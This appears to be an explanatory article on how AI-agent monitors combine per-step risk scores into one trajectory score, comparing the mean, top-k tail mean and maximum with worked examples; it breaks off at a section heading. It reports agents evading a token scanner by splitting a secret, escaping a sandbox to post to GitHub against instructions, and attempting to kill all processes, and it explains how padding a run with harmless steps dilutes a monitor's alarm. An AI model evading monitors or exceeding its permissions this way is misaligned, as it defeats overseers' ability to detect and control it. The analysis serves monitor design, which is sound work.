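# Combining per-step risk scores into one score for a long agent run: the tail mean, the maximum, and their weighted sum

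## Step risks, trajectories and the single score a monitor needs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a customer database, that works through a task by taking actions and reading the results. A monitor is a second system that checks the agent's behaviour for signs of failure or misconduct. Many monitors give each step a risk score, then combine the scores into one number for the whole run using a formula called the aggregation rule. The obvious rule is the plain average. The main alternatives are the average of only the riskiest steps and the single highest score, and some monitors use a weighted sum of those two. These rules can rank the same runs quite differently, and the differences tend to grow with the length of the run.

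### What a run looks like

*TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a sequence of triples: who acted (the agent or its user), what they did (a message or a tool call), and the observation that followed (a database record, an error, or the other party's reply). Each triple is a step, and the whole sequence of N steps is the trajectory. The paper runs its tests on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In a telecoms run, the agent might look up a customer's line, ask the customer to change a phone setting, read the reply and look up the line again. The run ends with an automatic check of whether the task succeeded.

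Other researchers count steps differently. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) record only the agent's actions and the resulting observations. The same conversation therefore has fewer steps in their notation than in one that also counts the user's messages, so step counts are only roughly comparable across papers.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may act for hours, days or even weeks, while Lin and colleagues cap their experimental runs at 50 steps. Two bad steps make up 4% of a 50-step run but only 0.04% of a 5,000-step run, so a rule for combining step scores that works on the research benchmarks may behave very differently in deployment.

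### Where step risks come from

The step risk r_t is the score of step t, and a higher score means a more suspicious step. It can come from a judge model, token probabilities, rule checks or a classifier on the agent's internal activations, and monitors often combine these.

A judge model is a language model instructed to rate behaviour. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives the name of the tool, a shortened version of its arguments and the context of the work so far, and returns a risk score. What such a score means depends largely on the prompt. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) instructs its judge to rate a whole planned trajectory at once, from 0 to 100. Its prompt defines 50 as having no idea and suggests reading the score as the probability that the plan contains something unethical. Even with that instruction, someone would have to check the ratings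 against outcomes before treating them as probabilities.

Token probabilities come from the agent itself. A language model assigns a probability p to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and the token's surprisal is −log p. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 and one with probability 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.00, so a step with only these two tokens has an average surprisal of 1.84. Tayebati and colleagues leave out numbers, common function words and highly predictable tokens before averaging, because these would dilute the signal. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses only the tokens of the committed action and ignores the reasoning before it. Liang, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *GRUET*, use the probabilities in a way that takes more compute. They sample the agent's reasoning several times at each turn, merge equivalent steps into a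 graph, and treat a more complex graph as a sign of greater uncertainty.

Surprisal measures how unsure the model was, not whether its action was wrong or harmful. An agent can repeat a useless tool call with complete confidence. Tayebati and colleagues therefore add signals for repetition, a mismatch between a tool call and its output, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply. They weight these three signals and take the largest of the four values, including surprisal, as the step risk.

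Rule checks are simpler. Pan and colleagues screen each tool call for patterns that look like personal data or secrets and for targets outside the system, then combine the result with the judge's score. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses tool-error and invalid-output flags, among other signals. Such checks take little compute and always give the same result for the same input, but an agent can evade them. OpenAI describes a model that encountered a scanner for authentication tokens, split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled it at run time, so the complete string never appeared.

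A classifier on internal activations needs access to the numbers inside the agent's neural network. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) uses a logistic regression to estimate the probability that the next step will be risky. Its inputs are summaries of those activations, entropy measurements, and facts about the situation such as the type of the previous action. A company that rents its model usually can't access the activations. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) applies the same kind of regression to observable behaviour and predicts from the run so far whether it will fail.

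These scores have different scales, which affects aggregation. A logistic regression returns a value between 0 and 1, while surprisal has no upper limit, so one very unlikely token can outweigh a lot of ordinary text. Some papers also score confidence, where lower values are worse. The minimum confidence over turns, one of the rules in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, therefore corresponds to the maximum step risk.

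### Why a monitor needs one number

Trajectory scores are most commonly used to decide which runs people review. The trade site SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests. Nobody can review that many runs by hand, so the monitor has to rank them.

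A monitor can also use the score to stop a run. Opoku and Banahene compare the trajectory score with a threshold. The system accepts the run if the score is at or below the threshold; otherwise it abstains, retrieves its evidence again, calls a safer tool or passes the case to a person. OpenAI's newer monitor evaluates the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user. Stopping a run is harder than ranking runs because the monitor must compute its score from the steps so far, without knowing how many remain.

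The third use is predicting failure before anyone has checked the result. Tayebati and colleagues test their score for this use by asking whether failed customer-service runs score higher than successful ones.

If step risks were true probabilities of failure and the steps failed independently, the chance that at least one step fails would be one minus the product of all the (1 − r_t). Opoku and Banahene use this formula, known as noisy-or, as their default score. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show why the score cannot in general be read as a probability. Suppose a run has two steps, each succeeds half the time, and both must succeed. Multiplying gives a success rate of one quarter. But if one coin toss decides both steps together, the true rate is one half, and if heads makes only the first step succeed and tails only the second, it is zero. The per-step probabilities are accurate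 in both cases. Agents may also retry and repair their mistakes, so a failed step need not mean a failed run.

Opoku and Banahene handle the dependence between steps by setting their threshold on completed past runs. This requires the runs to be comparable but allows the steps within a run to depend on each other. The noisy-or score also rises with the length of the run. Twenty harmless steps at a background risk of 0.10 already give a score of 0.88, which makes it hard to tell a bad run from a long one. The average, the tail mean and the maximum summarize the step risks rather than estimate the probability that a run fails, so their value depends on how well they separate bad runs from good ones.

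### The rules and how to measure them

Suppose a trajectory has ten steps with risks 0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Sorted from highest to lowest, the risks are 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and five values of 0.1. Sorted step risks are usually written r_(1) ≥ r_(2) ≥ … ≥ r_(N), so here r_(1) = 0.7 and r_(2) = 0.5.

The mean is the sum of all step risks divided by N:

(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.24

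The top-k tail mean is the average of the K highest step risks. K is the fraction k of N, rounded down, and at least 1. With k = 0.2, K is 2:

(0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.60

The maximum step risk is the highest single value:

r_(1) = 0.70

The tail mean lies between the mean and the maximum. It equals the mean when the fraction k is 1, and the maximum when k is small enough that K, the number of steps averaged, is 1. A variant, the fixed-count tail mean, uses the same K for every trajectory length. TRACER's score is a weighted sum of the top-k tail mean and the maximum. All of these rules ignore the order of the steps.

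To judge a rule one needs runs whose outcome is known. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless trajectories that the monitor flags at a given threshold. If 20 of 1,000 harmless runs score above the threshold:

20 / 1,000 = 2%

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed trajectory scores above a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two failed runs score 0.8 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first failed run outscores all three successes and the second outscores two of them:

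(3 + 2) / 6 = 0.83

An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing rules, but it can make a monitor look better than it is. A monitor with a respectable AUROC can still have a 2% false-alarm rate, which would produce 200,000 flags on ten million harmless runs. Lin and colleagues also warn that run length can mislead. If long runs fail more often, a score that merely rises with length will look predictive even if it detects nothing else.

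### Two meanings of "tail"

In statistics, the tail of a set of values is its extreme end. Here it means the steps with the highest risk, wherever in the run they occur. Some papers use the word for the end of the run in time. Liang and colleagues have a "tail-d%" rule that averages the final turns, and a separate "top-d%" rule that averages the highest-scoring ones. Their top-d% rule is the top-k tail mean under another name. Confusing the two rules can change the score substantially. In the ten-step trajectory above, the final two steps average 0.15, while the two riskiest average 0.60.

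*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for the reasoning text of a single model. Its "tail confidence" covers a fixed number of final tokens, for example the last 2,048. Its "bottom 10% group confidence" is closer to the tail mean, because it averages the least confident stretches of text wherever they occur.

Pan and colleagues use "tail" in the statistical sense, for the worst outcomes that might follow from an action. They estimate these outcomes by sampling several candidate outputs before the agent proceeds. The top-k tail mean instead summarises what has already happened in one run.

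### The running example

The calculations in later sections use an artificial run with two versions, one of 40 steps and one of 400. Both versions contain the same two critical steps, where a mistake decides the outcome. These steps have a risk of 0.90, and every other step has a risk of 0.10. Critical steps therefore make up 5% of the short version and 0.5% of the long one. For comparison, a harmless run of the same length has a risk of 0.10 at every step.

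The example is simpler than real runs in two ways. In real runs, the scores of ordinary steps vary around their background level, and some are high by chance. Critical steps are also hard to identify, even afterwards. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* uses a language model to look for the "key step" of a failed run, defined as the earliest error that the agent never corrects. On 150 trajectories that people had also labelled, the model's choice was within one step of theirs 80% of the time. That definition allows only one key step per failed run, whereas the running example has two critical steps.

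### What a failure can look like

The simplest pattern is a single spike, in which the step score jumps once and then falls back. One of OpenAI's incidents would come close to this pattern if the step score reflected the danger. A model whose shell commands kept hanging issued a command that would have killed every process it was permitted to kill on that machine, but the command timed out.

The running example shows a few scattered spikes, with ordinary work between separate mistakes. An attentive judge might produce the same pattern for the split authentication token if other work separated the blocked attempt, the splitting and the reassembly. A judge that sees each action in isolation might produce no spikes.

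Bad steps can also come in a row. An agent caught in a loop produces a block of near-identical actions, which TRACER's repetition signal is meant to detect. OpenAI's model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain it) so that it could publish results on GitHub, although it had been told to post them only to Slack. Such a search would probably show up as a long stretch of raised risk.

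In the remaining pattern, risk is slightly raised throughout the run and no step stands out. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that drift away from the authorised task while using legitimate tools in plausible ways. It tests nine step-level measures with three evaluator models, and the best combination reached an AUROC of 0.73. When a language model instead rated the same runs on whether the agent was keeping to its role, its goal and its evidence, AUROC rose to between 0.97 and 0.99. The pattern therefore depends on the step score as well as on the failure, and a better score can reveal differences in risk that a weaker one misses. Risk can also climb slowly, as in a synthetic conversation from *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) in which each fragment of a harmful request raises the accumulated risk slightly.

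It is unclear how common each pattern is. Tayebati and colleagues base their method on the view that failures come from sparse critical episodes and seldom from uniformly raised uncertainty. Liang and colleagues plot average uncertainty over coding runs by one model, and the curve for failed runs lies above the curve for successful ones most of the way, especially in the first tenth and the last quarter. Risk that stayed high throughout each failed run would produce this gap, but so could a single spike at a different point in each run, because averaging over many runs would spread the spikes into a similar curve.

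## Why the average over a whole run hides brief failures

Take a trajectory of N steps in which m critical steps have risk s and the other N − m steps have risk b. The mean is

(m·s + (N − m)·b) / N = b + m(s − b)/N

The first term, b, is the background score, which is all a harmless run would get. The second term, m(s − b)/N, is what the failure adds. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the run, an effect usually called dilution.

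In the running example, two critical steps at 0.90 stand out from a background of 0.10, so m(s − b) is 2 × 0.80 = 1.6:

40 steps: 0.10 + 1.6/40 = 0.140

400 steps: 0.10 + 1.6/400 = 0.104

An alarm set at 0.13 catches the short version but misses the long one, because it sounds only when 1.6/N is more than 0.03, which is true for runs of up to 53 steps. An agent could avoid the alarm by adding 14 harmless steps to the 40-step run, without making either of the critical steps look less suspicious.

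If the monitor updates the mean after every step, the timing of the failure matters too. Suppose the critical steps are 19 and 20. The running mean reaches 0.18 at step 20 and stays above 0.13 until step 53, so the alarm sounds in time. If the critical steps are 399 and 400, the running mean never gets above 0.104.

This argument assumes that longer runs don't contain more critical steps. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) makes this true by definition. It defines the critical step as the earliest error whose correction, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones going well, would have turned the failed run into a success. A failed run therefore has only one critical step, however long it is. But a monitor scores how each step looks, and one early mistake can make many later steps look bad. Lin and colleagues point out that an early misreading of the environment can affect every later decision.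 If those decisions also get high scores, the number of high-risk steps grows with the run and the average keeps much of its signal.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured dilution directly in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, though on prompts rather than agent runs. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest one scores each token of the prompt and averages the scores. They set its threshold on short prompts, then tested it on harmful requests surrounded by code from public repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. A version that used the highest value of a short moving average missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but it wrongly flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the simplest classifier.

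### Lowering the threshold for long runs

Kramár and colleagues used the same threshold at every length, so their result doesn't show whether the average would have worked with a lower threshold for long prompts. It would if step scores had no noise, because any threshold between 0.100 and 0.104 would then separate the failing 400-step run from the harmless one.

Real scores vary, so harmless runs don't all score exactly 0.100. Suppose each step's score varies independently around its expected value, with a standard deviation of σ. The mean of N steps then has a standard deviation of σ/√N. This noise shrinks as the run gets longer, but the signal shrinks faster, as 1/N. Dividing one by the other gives the separation between failing and harmless runs, in standard deviations:

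[m(s − b)/N] / [σ/√N] = m(s − b) / (σ√N)

The table below uses the running example with σ = 0.1. The last column uses a separate threshold for each run length, chosen so that 2% of harmless runs trigger the alarm, assuming the mean is normally distributed.

| Steps | Mean of failing run | Noise in the mean | Separation | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1400 | 0.0158 | 2.53 | 68% |
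| 400 | 0.1040 | 0.0050 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 4,000 | 0.1004 | 0.0016 | 0.25 | 4% |

Adjusting the threshold helps, but at 4,000 steps the monitor still flags only 4% of failing runs and 2% of harmless ones, which is of little practical use. To keep the separation at 2.53 when a run grows from 40 steps to 400, the number of critical steps would have to increase by a factor of √10, from two to six or seven.

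The assumption that scores vary independently is also generous to the average. Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps of a run are correlated, and that the correlation became substantial in the longer runs they tested, which came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks. They measured errors, not risk scores, but the scores probably move together as well, because a judge that finds a task confusing is likely to find it confusing at many steps. If every pair of steps has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the mean is

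σ √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

As N grows, this noise levels off near σ√ρ instead of falling to zero. A correlation of only 0.05 reduces the separation from 2.53 to 1.47 at 40 steps, and from 0.80 to 0.17 at 400. If the correlation fades quickly with the distance between steps, it still increases the noise, but the noise falls roughly as 1/√N.

Differences between tasks also hide brief failures. Some harmless work gets higher risk scores than other harmless work, so a 400-step run that has no mistakes but averages 0.105 would rank above the failing run, which averages 0.104.

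### Weighting some steps more than others

A weighted average can give important steps more influence, and it commonly favours recent ones. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) examines a version for scoring conversations in which the weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. In a long run, the final step then has about a third more influence than in a plain average, but its share of the total weight still shrinks as 1/N. If the two critical steps come at the end of the 400-step run, these weights raise the score from 0.104 to about 0.105.

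A learned model can also set the weights by estimating which steps matter. Suppose it gives each critical step 50 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the 40-step run, the critical steps then make up 72% of the total weight and the score is 0.68. In the 400-step run, they make up 20% and the score is 0.26. This is far better than the plain average of 0.104, but the hundreds of small weights still add up and dilute the critical steps.

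Kramár and colleagues tested a classifier with learned weights of this kind, called an attention probe. When they trained it only on shorter prompts, it missed 87.88% of the long attacks. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced this to 1.34%, but training took 22 times the resources. Learned weights can therefore work on long prompts, but in this case they needed long training examples.

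Averaging can also make a step scorer harder to train. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) study detectors of factual errors that learn only from labels on whole answers. If a detector averages over T tokens, each token has only 1/T of the influence on the result, so training makes a correspondingly small correction to how the detector reads it. They compare this with a detector that keeps the maximum of each internal feature, assuming that at most s tokens carry information about any given feature and the rest contribute nothing. For answers that contain an error, the squared size of the training signal is then larger with the maximum by a factor of at least a constant times (T/s)². The proof compares the two detectors at the same parameter values and does not establish that the maximum detector trains faster overall.

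Whatever the weights, a weighted average has a ceiling. Let the weights w_1, …, w_N be non-negative with a positive sum W. No step risk is greater than the highest one, r_(1), so replacing every risk with r_(1) can't lower the result:

(w_1·r_1 + … + w_N·r_N) / W ≤ (w_1·r_(1) + … + w_N·r_(1)) / W = r_(1)

If every step has the same risk, the score equals that risk, no matter how long the run is. Four steps at 0.5 score 0.5, and so do 400. Prolonged moderate risk therefore never raises the score above that of a single step.

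The mathematics is elementary, but Corll usefully spells out what it means for monitors. He calls the result the weighted average ceiling, proves it for equal scores and states the general bound. He also tested it on nine multi-turn attacks he wrote, with an alarm threshold of 0.7. Five scored between 0.3 and 0.5, even though every user turn matched a suspicious pattern.

Corll's formula gives different scores to an attack that scores 0.5 on every turn and a single suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation, although he also claims the two are indistinguishable. In a four-turn conversation with one turn at 0.5 and the rest at zero, his weighted average is 0.17 if the suspicious turn comes last and 0.08 if it comes first, while the persistent attack averages 0.50. More bad turns bring the average closer to the highest single-turn score but can't push it past that score, so it never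 reaches a threshold set above every individual score.

Like the average, the tail mean, the maximum and any mixture of the two can't exceed the highest step risk. This shared limit gives no reason to prefer them to the average, but it is a reason to consider formulas that add to the score when risk persists, such as the one Corll proposes.

### Where the average works well

The average works well when risk is higher throughout a run. Suppose a failure raises the expected score of every step by a small amount δ, as gradual drift from the task might. The mean rises by δ whatever the number of steps N, while independent noise with standard deviation σ per step shrinks to σ/√N in the mean. The separation between failing and normal runs, measured in standard deviations, is therefore δ√N/σ, which grows with the length of the run. With δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, it is 1.26 at 40 steps and 4.00 at 400.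 At a 2% false-alarm rate, the monitor would catch 22% of failing 40-step runs and 97% of failing 400-step runs, although no single step would look unusual.

Between the two extremes, if the number of critical steps grows faster than √N, where N is the run length, the average separates failing runs from harmless ones better as runs get longer. If it grows more slowly, the separation gets worse. Correlated scores limit the benefit here as well. With ρ = 0.05, the separation for the 400-step run with uniformly raised scores is only 0.87.

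Evidence from the reasoning text of single models suggests that the average is often informative. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 attempts at each of 30 competition mathematics problems and found that average confidence distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones, although confidence in the least confident 10% of stretches separated them more clearly. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) normally measures confidence from the least probable 10% of tokens, but switching to the mean over all tokens left its rankings almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.983. This may be because confidence is lower throughout an attempt when the problem is hard for the model, so the tail and the mean rise and fall together.

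Averaging also reduces the effect of noise in the per-step scores. Lin and colleagues note that token-level uncertainty can spike because of harmless formatting choices, and that a model's ratings of its own work vary from one sample to the next. A single false score of 0.90 in a harmless 400-step run raises the mean only from 0.100 to 0.102. Averaging dilutes real spikes in the same way, so it also hides brief failures.

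Filtering the scores before combining them may not avoid this trade-off. Lin and colleagues describe a method that separates passing fluctuations from lasting changes in reliability. But a real mistake may also last for only one step, and a filter designed to remove brief spikes could remove it too.

With the mean, the expected score of a harmless run is also b at any length, so unlike with noisy-or, long runs don't trigger more false alarms just because they are long.

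### Averages over many runs

Evaluation reports often average over runs as well as over steps, and this can also hide failures because the many good runs dilute a rare bad one. As Pan and colleagues describe it, if a disastrous outcome has probability ε and cost C, and everything else costs almost nothing, the expected cost is about εC. An agent that causes a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 10,000, and none in the rest, has an average cost of 0.1, the same as an agent that causes a cost of 0.1 in every run. Replacing the average within each run with a maximum would not fix this, because the rare bad run would still be averaged with all the others.

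Pooling can also hide a problem that appears only at certain points in a run. Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated confidence with their success at several checkpoints along each run. Pooling the checkpoints hid the agents' overconfidence late in the runs, which the researchers saw only when they looked at each checkpoint separately.

AUROC is itself an average over pairs of runs, so it can conceal dilution in the same way. Suppose 95% of the failed runs in a test are short, and each has a 96% chance of outscoring a random successful run. The other 5% are long, and their chance is only 50% because the average has diluted their critical steps. The overall AUROC is

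0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.937

A reader who saw only this figure would think the monitor was good, although it does no better than chance on long runs. Reporting separate figures for short and long runs would show the difference.

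## The top-k tail mean: averaging only the riskiest steps

The top-k tail mean reduces dilution by leaving out most of the ordinary steps. The monitor sorts the step risks from highest to lowest and averages the first K, where K is kN rounded down, and at least 1:

tail mean = (r_(1) + r_(2) + … + r_(K)) / K

With k = 0.1, K is 4 in the 40-step running example, so the two critical steps share the average with two ordinary ones:

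(2 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.10) / 4 = 0.50

In the 400-step version K is 40, and they share it with 38:

(2 × 0.90 + 38 × 0.10) / 40 = 0.14

The plain averages of the same runs are 0.14 and 0.104. The tail mean is higher in both cases, but it also falls steeply as the run gets longer.

### Where the formula comes from

Tayebati and colleagues call this statistic an empirical conditional value at risk, a term from finance. For a bank's losses over 1,000 days, the value at risk at the 5% level is the loss that separates the worst 50 days from the rest. The conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss over those 50 days. If the loss on the worst day doubles, the conditional value at risk rises but the value at risk stays the same.

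Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), found another fault in value at risk: two portfolios held together can have a higher value at risk than the sum of their separate ones. Expected shortfall doesn't have this fault. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000), showed how to compute it by choosing the best cutoff and adding up the losses above it. For a single trajectory the best cutoff is the K-th highest step risk, which gives another way to write the tail mean:

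tail mean = r_(K) + (1/K) × (total excess of all step risks above r_(K))

In the 400-step example, the cutoff is 0.10 and the two critical steps exceed it by 1.6 in total, so the score is 0.10 + 1.6/40 = 0.14.

Fan, Lyu and colleagues brought the same average into machine learning in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017). They train a classifier to reduce the average of its k largest errors, where k is a count, not a fraction. Training on the average of all errors can neglect a rare class of examples, while training on only the largest error can let one mislabelled example dominate. Similarly, averaging all of a run's step risks can hide a few risky steps, while taking the maximum can let one wrongly scored step determine the run's score.

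### Tails over steps, outcomes and runs

The top-k tail mean averages the riskiest steps of one run, just as a bank averages its worst days. Two papers on agents apply the same mathematics to something other than days or steps.

Pan and colleagues sample outcomes of a proposed action and average their costs from about the 95th percentile upwards, giving the highest the most weight. With 20 samples, this tail contains two outcomes. The agent may take the action if the average fits within the risk budget remaining for the whole run.

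In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) take the tail over many runs to choose between chains of agents, such as two routes by which a drone could reach a room. Each run's loss is the largest incurred by any agent in the chain, and they compare the chains by their worst runs.

Suppose an agent completes 100 runs of 40 steps each. Two of them contain the critical steps of the running example, and the other 98 stay at 0.10 throughout. Averaging the highest step risk from each of the five worst runs gives (2 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.10) / 5 = 0.42. This average describes the agent as a whole and could help a company decide whether to deploy it. The top-k tail mean scores each run separately, giving 0.50 to the two bad runs and 0.10 to the rest, so a reviewer can tell which runs to inspect.

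When Pan and colleagues replaced their tail measure with an average, attacks that added malicious instructions to the user's prompt succeeded against GPT-4o 71.75% of the time, up from 40.35%. The result supports checking the worst outcomes of an action before taking it, but it doesn't show whether a monitor should average the risk scores of the riskiest steps in a finished run.

### How the score falls with length

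If the m critical steps all fit in the tail, the tail mean without noise is

b + m(s − b)/K ≈ b + m(s − b)/(kN)

This formula has kN where the plain average has N, so with k = 0.1 the failure adds ten times as much to the score, but the addition still shrinks as 1/N. An alarm at 0.13 catches the two critical steps in runs of up to 539 steps, compared with 53 for the average. To hide them in a 40-step run, an agent would have to add 500 harmless steps instead of 14. That would be hard for an agent with a limited number of steps, but perhaps not for one that works for days.

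The tail mean is not diluted while critical steps fill the tail. In the running example, they fill it up to step 29 because K is at most 2 until then. A longer run also causes no dilution if the number of critical steps grows in proportion to its length. For example, if 5% of the steps are critical at every length, the tail mean with k = 0.1 stays at 0.50.

### The gain when scores are noisy

In practice, harmless steps' scores vary around 0.10, and the tail mean averages the highest of them. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the top tenth starts 1.28σ above their mean and averages about 1.75σ above it. With σ = 0.1, a long harmless run therefore has a tail mean of about 0.275, and the monitor's threshold must be higher than that.

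Now suppose that one step moves from the background level to 3σ above it. The plain average rises by 3σ/N. In the tail, the step displaces another one at the cutoff, so the tail mean rises by only the difference between them, divided by K:

(3 − 1.28)σ / (0.1N) = 17.2σ/N

The tail mean is also noisier. By the cutoff formula, its noise comes from the excesses above the cutoff. Small errors in the cutoff itself hardly matter, because the best cutoff sits at a minimum of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The excess of one ordinary step, counted as zero if the step is below the cutoff, has a standard deviation of 0.193σ. Dividing by k and by √N gives the noise in the tail mean, about 1.93σ/√N, compared with σ/√N for the plain average. The separations, in standard deviations, are then

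plain average: 3/√N

tail mean: 17.2/(1.93√N) = 8.9/√N

The tail mean separates the runs about three times as well as the average does at any run length. As runs get longer, both separations shrink at the same rate, so the tail mean still matches the average when its runs are almost nine times as long.

The tail mean's advantage over the average grows with the size of the spikes. In the running example, the critical steps are 8σ above the background. At 400 steps, the tail mean separates the failing run from a harmless one by about 3.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 for the average. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the tail mean catches about nine in ten failing runs, while the average catches one in ten. At 4,000 steps, these detection rates fall to about 17% for the tail mean and 4% for the average.

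Correlated scores reduce the benefit of the tail mean too. If some runs score higher than others at every step, their tails are also higher. With the correlation of 0.05 used earlier for the average, the tail mean's separation at 400 steps drops from 3.5 to about 1.4, which is still far better than the average's 0.17.

### Averaging a fixed number of steps

The fixed-count tail mean avoids dilution by using the same K for every run. With K = 4 and no noise in the per-step scores, the running example scores 0.50 at 40 steps, at 400 and at any greater length. With noise, the score of a harmless run tends to rise as the run gets longer, because there are more chances for a few steps to score high. The maximum tends to rise for the same reason.

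The table gives the approximate expected scores in the running example with normal noise of σ = 0.1.

| Steps | Harmless run, top 10% | Failing run, top 10% | Harmless run, top 4 | Failing run, top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.269 | 0.596 | 0.269 | 0.596 |
| 400 | 0.275 | 0.308 | 0.361 | 0.640 |
| 4,000 | 0.275 | 0.279 | 0.432 | 0.674 |

When the mean covers the top 10% of steps, harmless runs score nearly the same at every length, but the failing run's score falls towards theirs as it gets longer. Averaging only the top four steps keeps the failing run's score well above those of harmless runs of the same length. However, harmless runs then score higher as they get longer, so a threshold that flags 2% of harmless 40-step runs would flag most harmless 400-step runs.

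If the monitor sets a separate threshold for each run length, the fixed count works much better on this example. At 400 steps it separates the two runs by about 12 standard deviations, compared with 3.5 for the top 10%. But the result depends on the size of the spikes. In a 4,000-step run, about five ordinary steps will exceed 3σ by chance, so a critical step at 3σ gets into the top four only about one time in five. It always gets into the top 10%, but has a small effect on the mean there.

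### Rounding in short runs

K must be a whole number, so the score can jump when K changes. With k = 0.1, K is 1 for every run shorter than 20 steps, and the tail mean equals the maximum. Suppose a run has a single early step at 0.90 and all the others are at 0.10. It scores 0.90 up to step 19. At step 20, K becomes 2 and the score drops to 0.50, even though step 20 was harmless and the 0.90 step is still included in the average. The score stays at 0.50 until step 29 and drops to 0.37 at step 30.

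A monitor with its alarm at 0.60 would therefore flag this run if it checked after 19 steps and clear it if it checked after 20. Rounding also makes a tail mean with k = 0.1 equal to the maximum for every run with fewer than 20 steps, so a benchmark made up only of such runs can't show which is better.

The finance literature has a remedy. Acerbi and Tasche, in *On the Coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002), define expected shortfall so that an outcome on the boundary of the tail counts only in part. For a run of 15 steps, kN is 1.5, so the riskiest step would get full weight and the second half weight:

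(0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10) / 1.5 = 0.63

The score would then decline gradually from 0.90 at step 10 to 0.50 at step 20. This removes the jump, but the dilution remains.

### Evidence from reasoning text

Fu and colleagues tested similar rules on reasoning text for DeepConf, a method for choosing among many attempts at the same problem. They measure a model's confidence at each token by how concentrated its probability is on the leading candidates for the next token, then average this over overlapping windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens. They tested the average of the least confident 10% of windows, which corresponds to the tail mean, and the single least confident window, which corresponds to the maximum.

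The test covered 23 pairings of five open-weight models with sets of competition mathematics or graduate-level science questions. For each question, the researchers drew 512 attempts from a pool of 4,096, kept the 10% (about 51) with the highest confidence scores, and chose the answer by a vote weighted by confidence. They averaged the results over 64 draws.

| Score used to choose the attempts | Average accuracy |
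|---|---|
| None (majority vote of all 512) | 83.0% |
| Mean over the whole attempt | 83.9% |
| Least confident 50% of windows | 84.0% |
| Least confident 10% of windows | 84.0% |
| Least confident window, 512 tokens | 83.5% |
| Least confident window, 1,024 tokens | 84.0% |
| Least confident window, 2,048 tokens | 84.4% |
| Mean over the final 10% of tokens | 84.6% |

These differences are small, and the advantage over the whole-attempt mean is less consistent than it appears from the averages. Choosing by the least confident 10% of windows beat choosing by the mean in 8 combinations, lost in 12 and tied in 3. Its overall accuracy is level with the mean's only because of one combination, GPT-OSS-120B on problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament. There, choosing by the mean gave 80.3% accuracy, the least confident 10% gave 90.5% and the least confident window gave 92.0%, all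 below the 92.9% from a plain majority vote. Without that combination, the mean leads the least confident 10% by about 0.4 percentage points and is level with the least confident window.

The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for replacing the mean with a tail. The test is also indirect, because many different sets of attempts can produce the same winning answer. When Fu and colleagues kept all 512 attempts and used the scores only as voting weights, the mean, the least confident 10% and the least confident window all averaged 83.0% accuracy.

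The two tail scores probably perform alike because the windows overlap heavily. Neighbouring windows of 2,048 tokens differ by only one token at each end, so the windows containing a single dip in confidence can make up much of the bottom 10%. The steps of an agent run don't overlap like this, and its tail mean and maximum can differ much more.

DeepConf uses the least confident window to decide during generation whether to abandon an attempt. That score cannot rise as the text gets longer, so an attempt that drops below the threshold would fail the final check anyway. The average of the least confident 10% of windows can rise when more confident text follows, just as an agent's tail mean can fall after harmless steps. Fu and colleagues stopped weak attempts early and ended sampling once the answers agreed, which cut generated tokens by up to 84.7% compared with a full majority vote.

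### How much the fraction and the grouping matter

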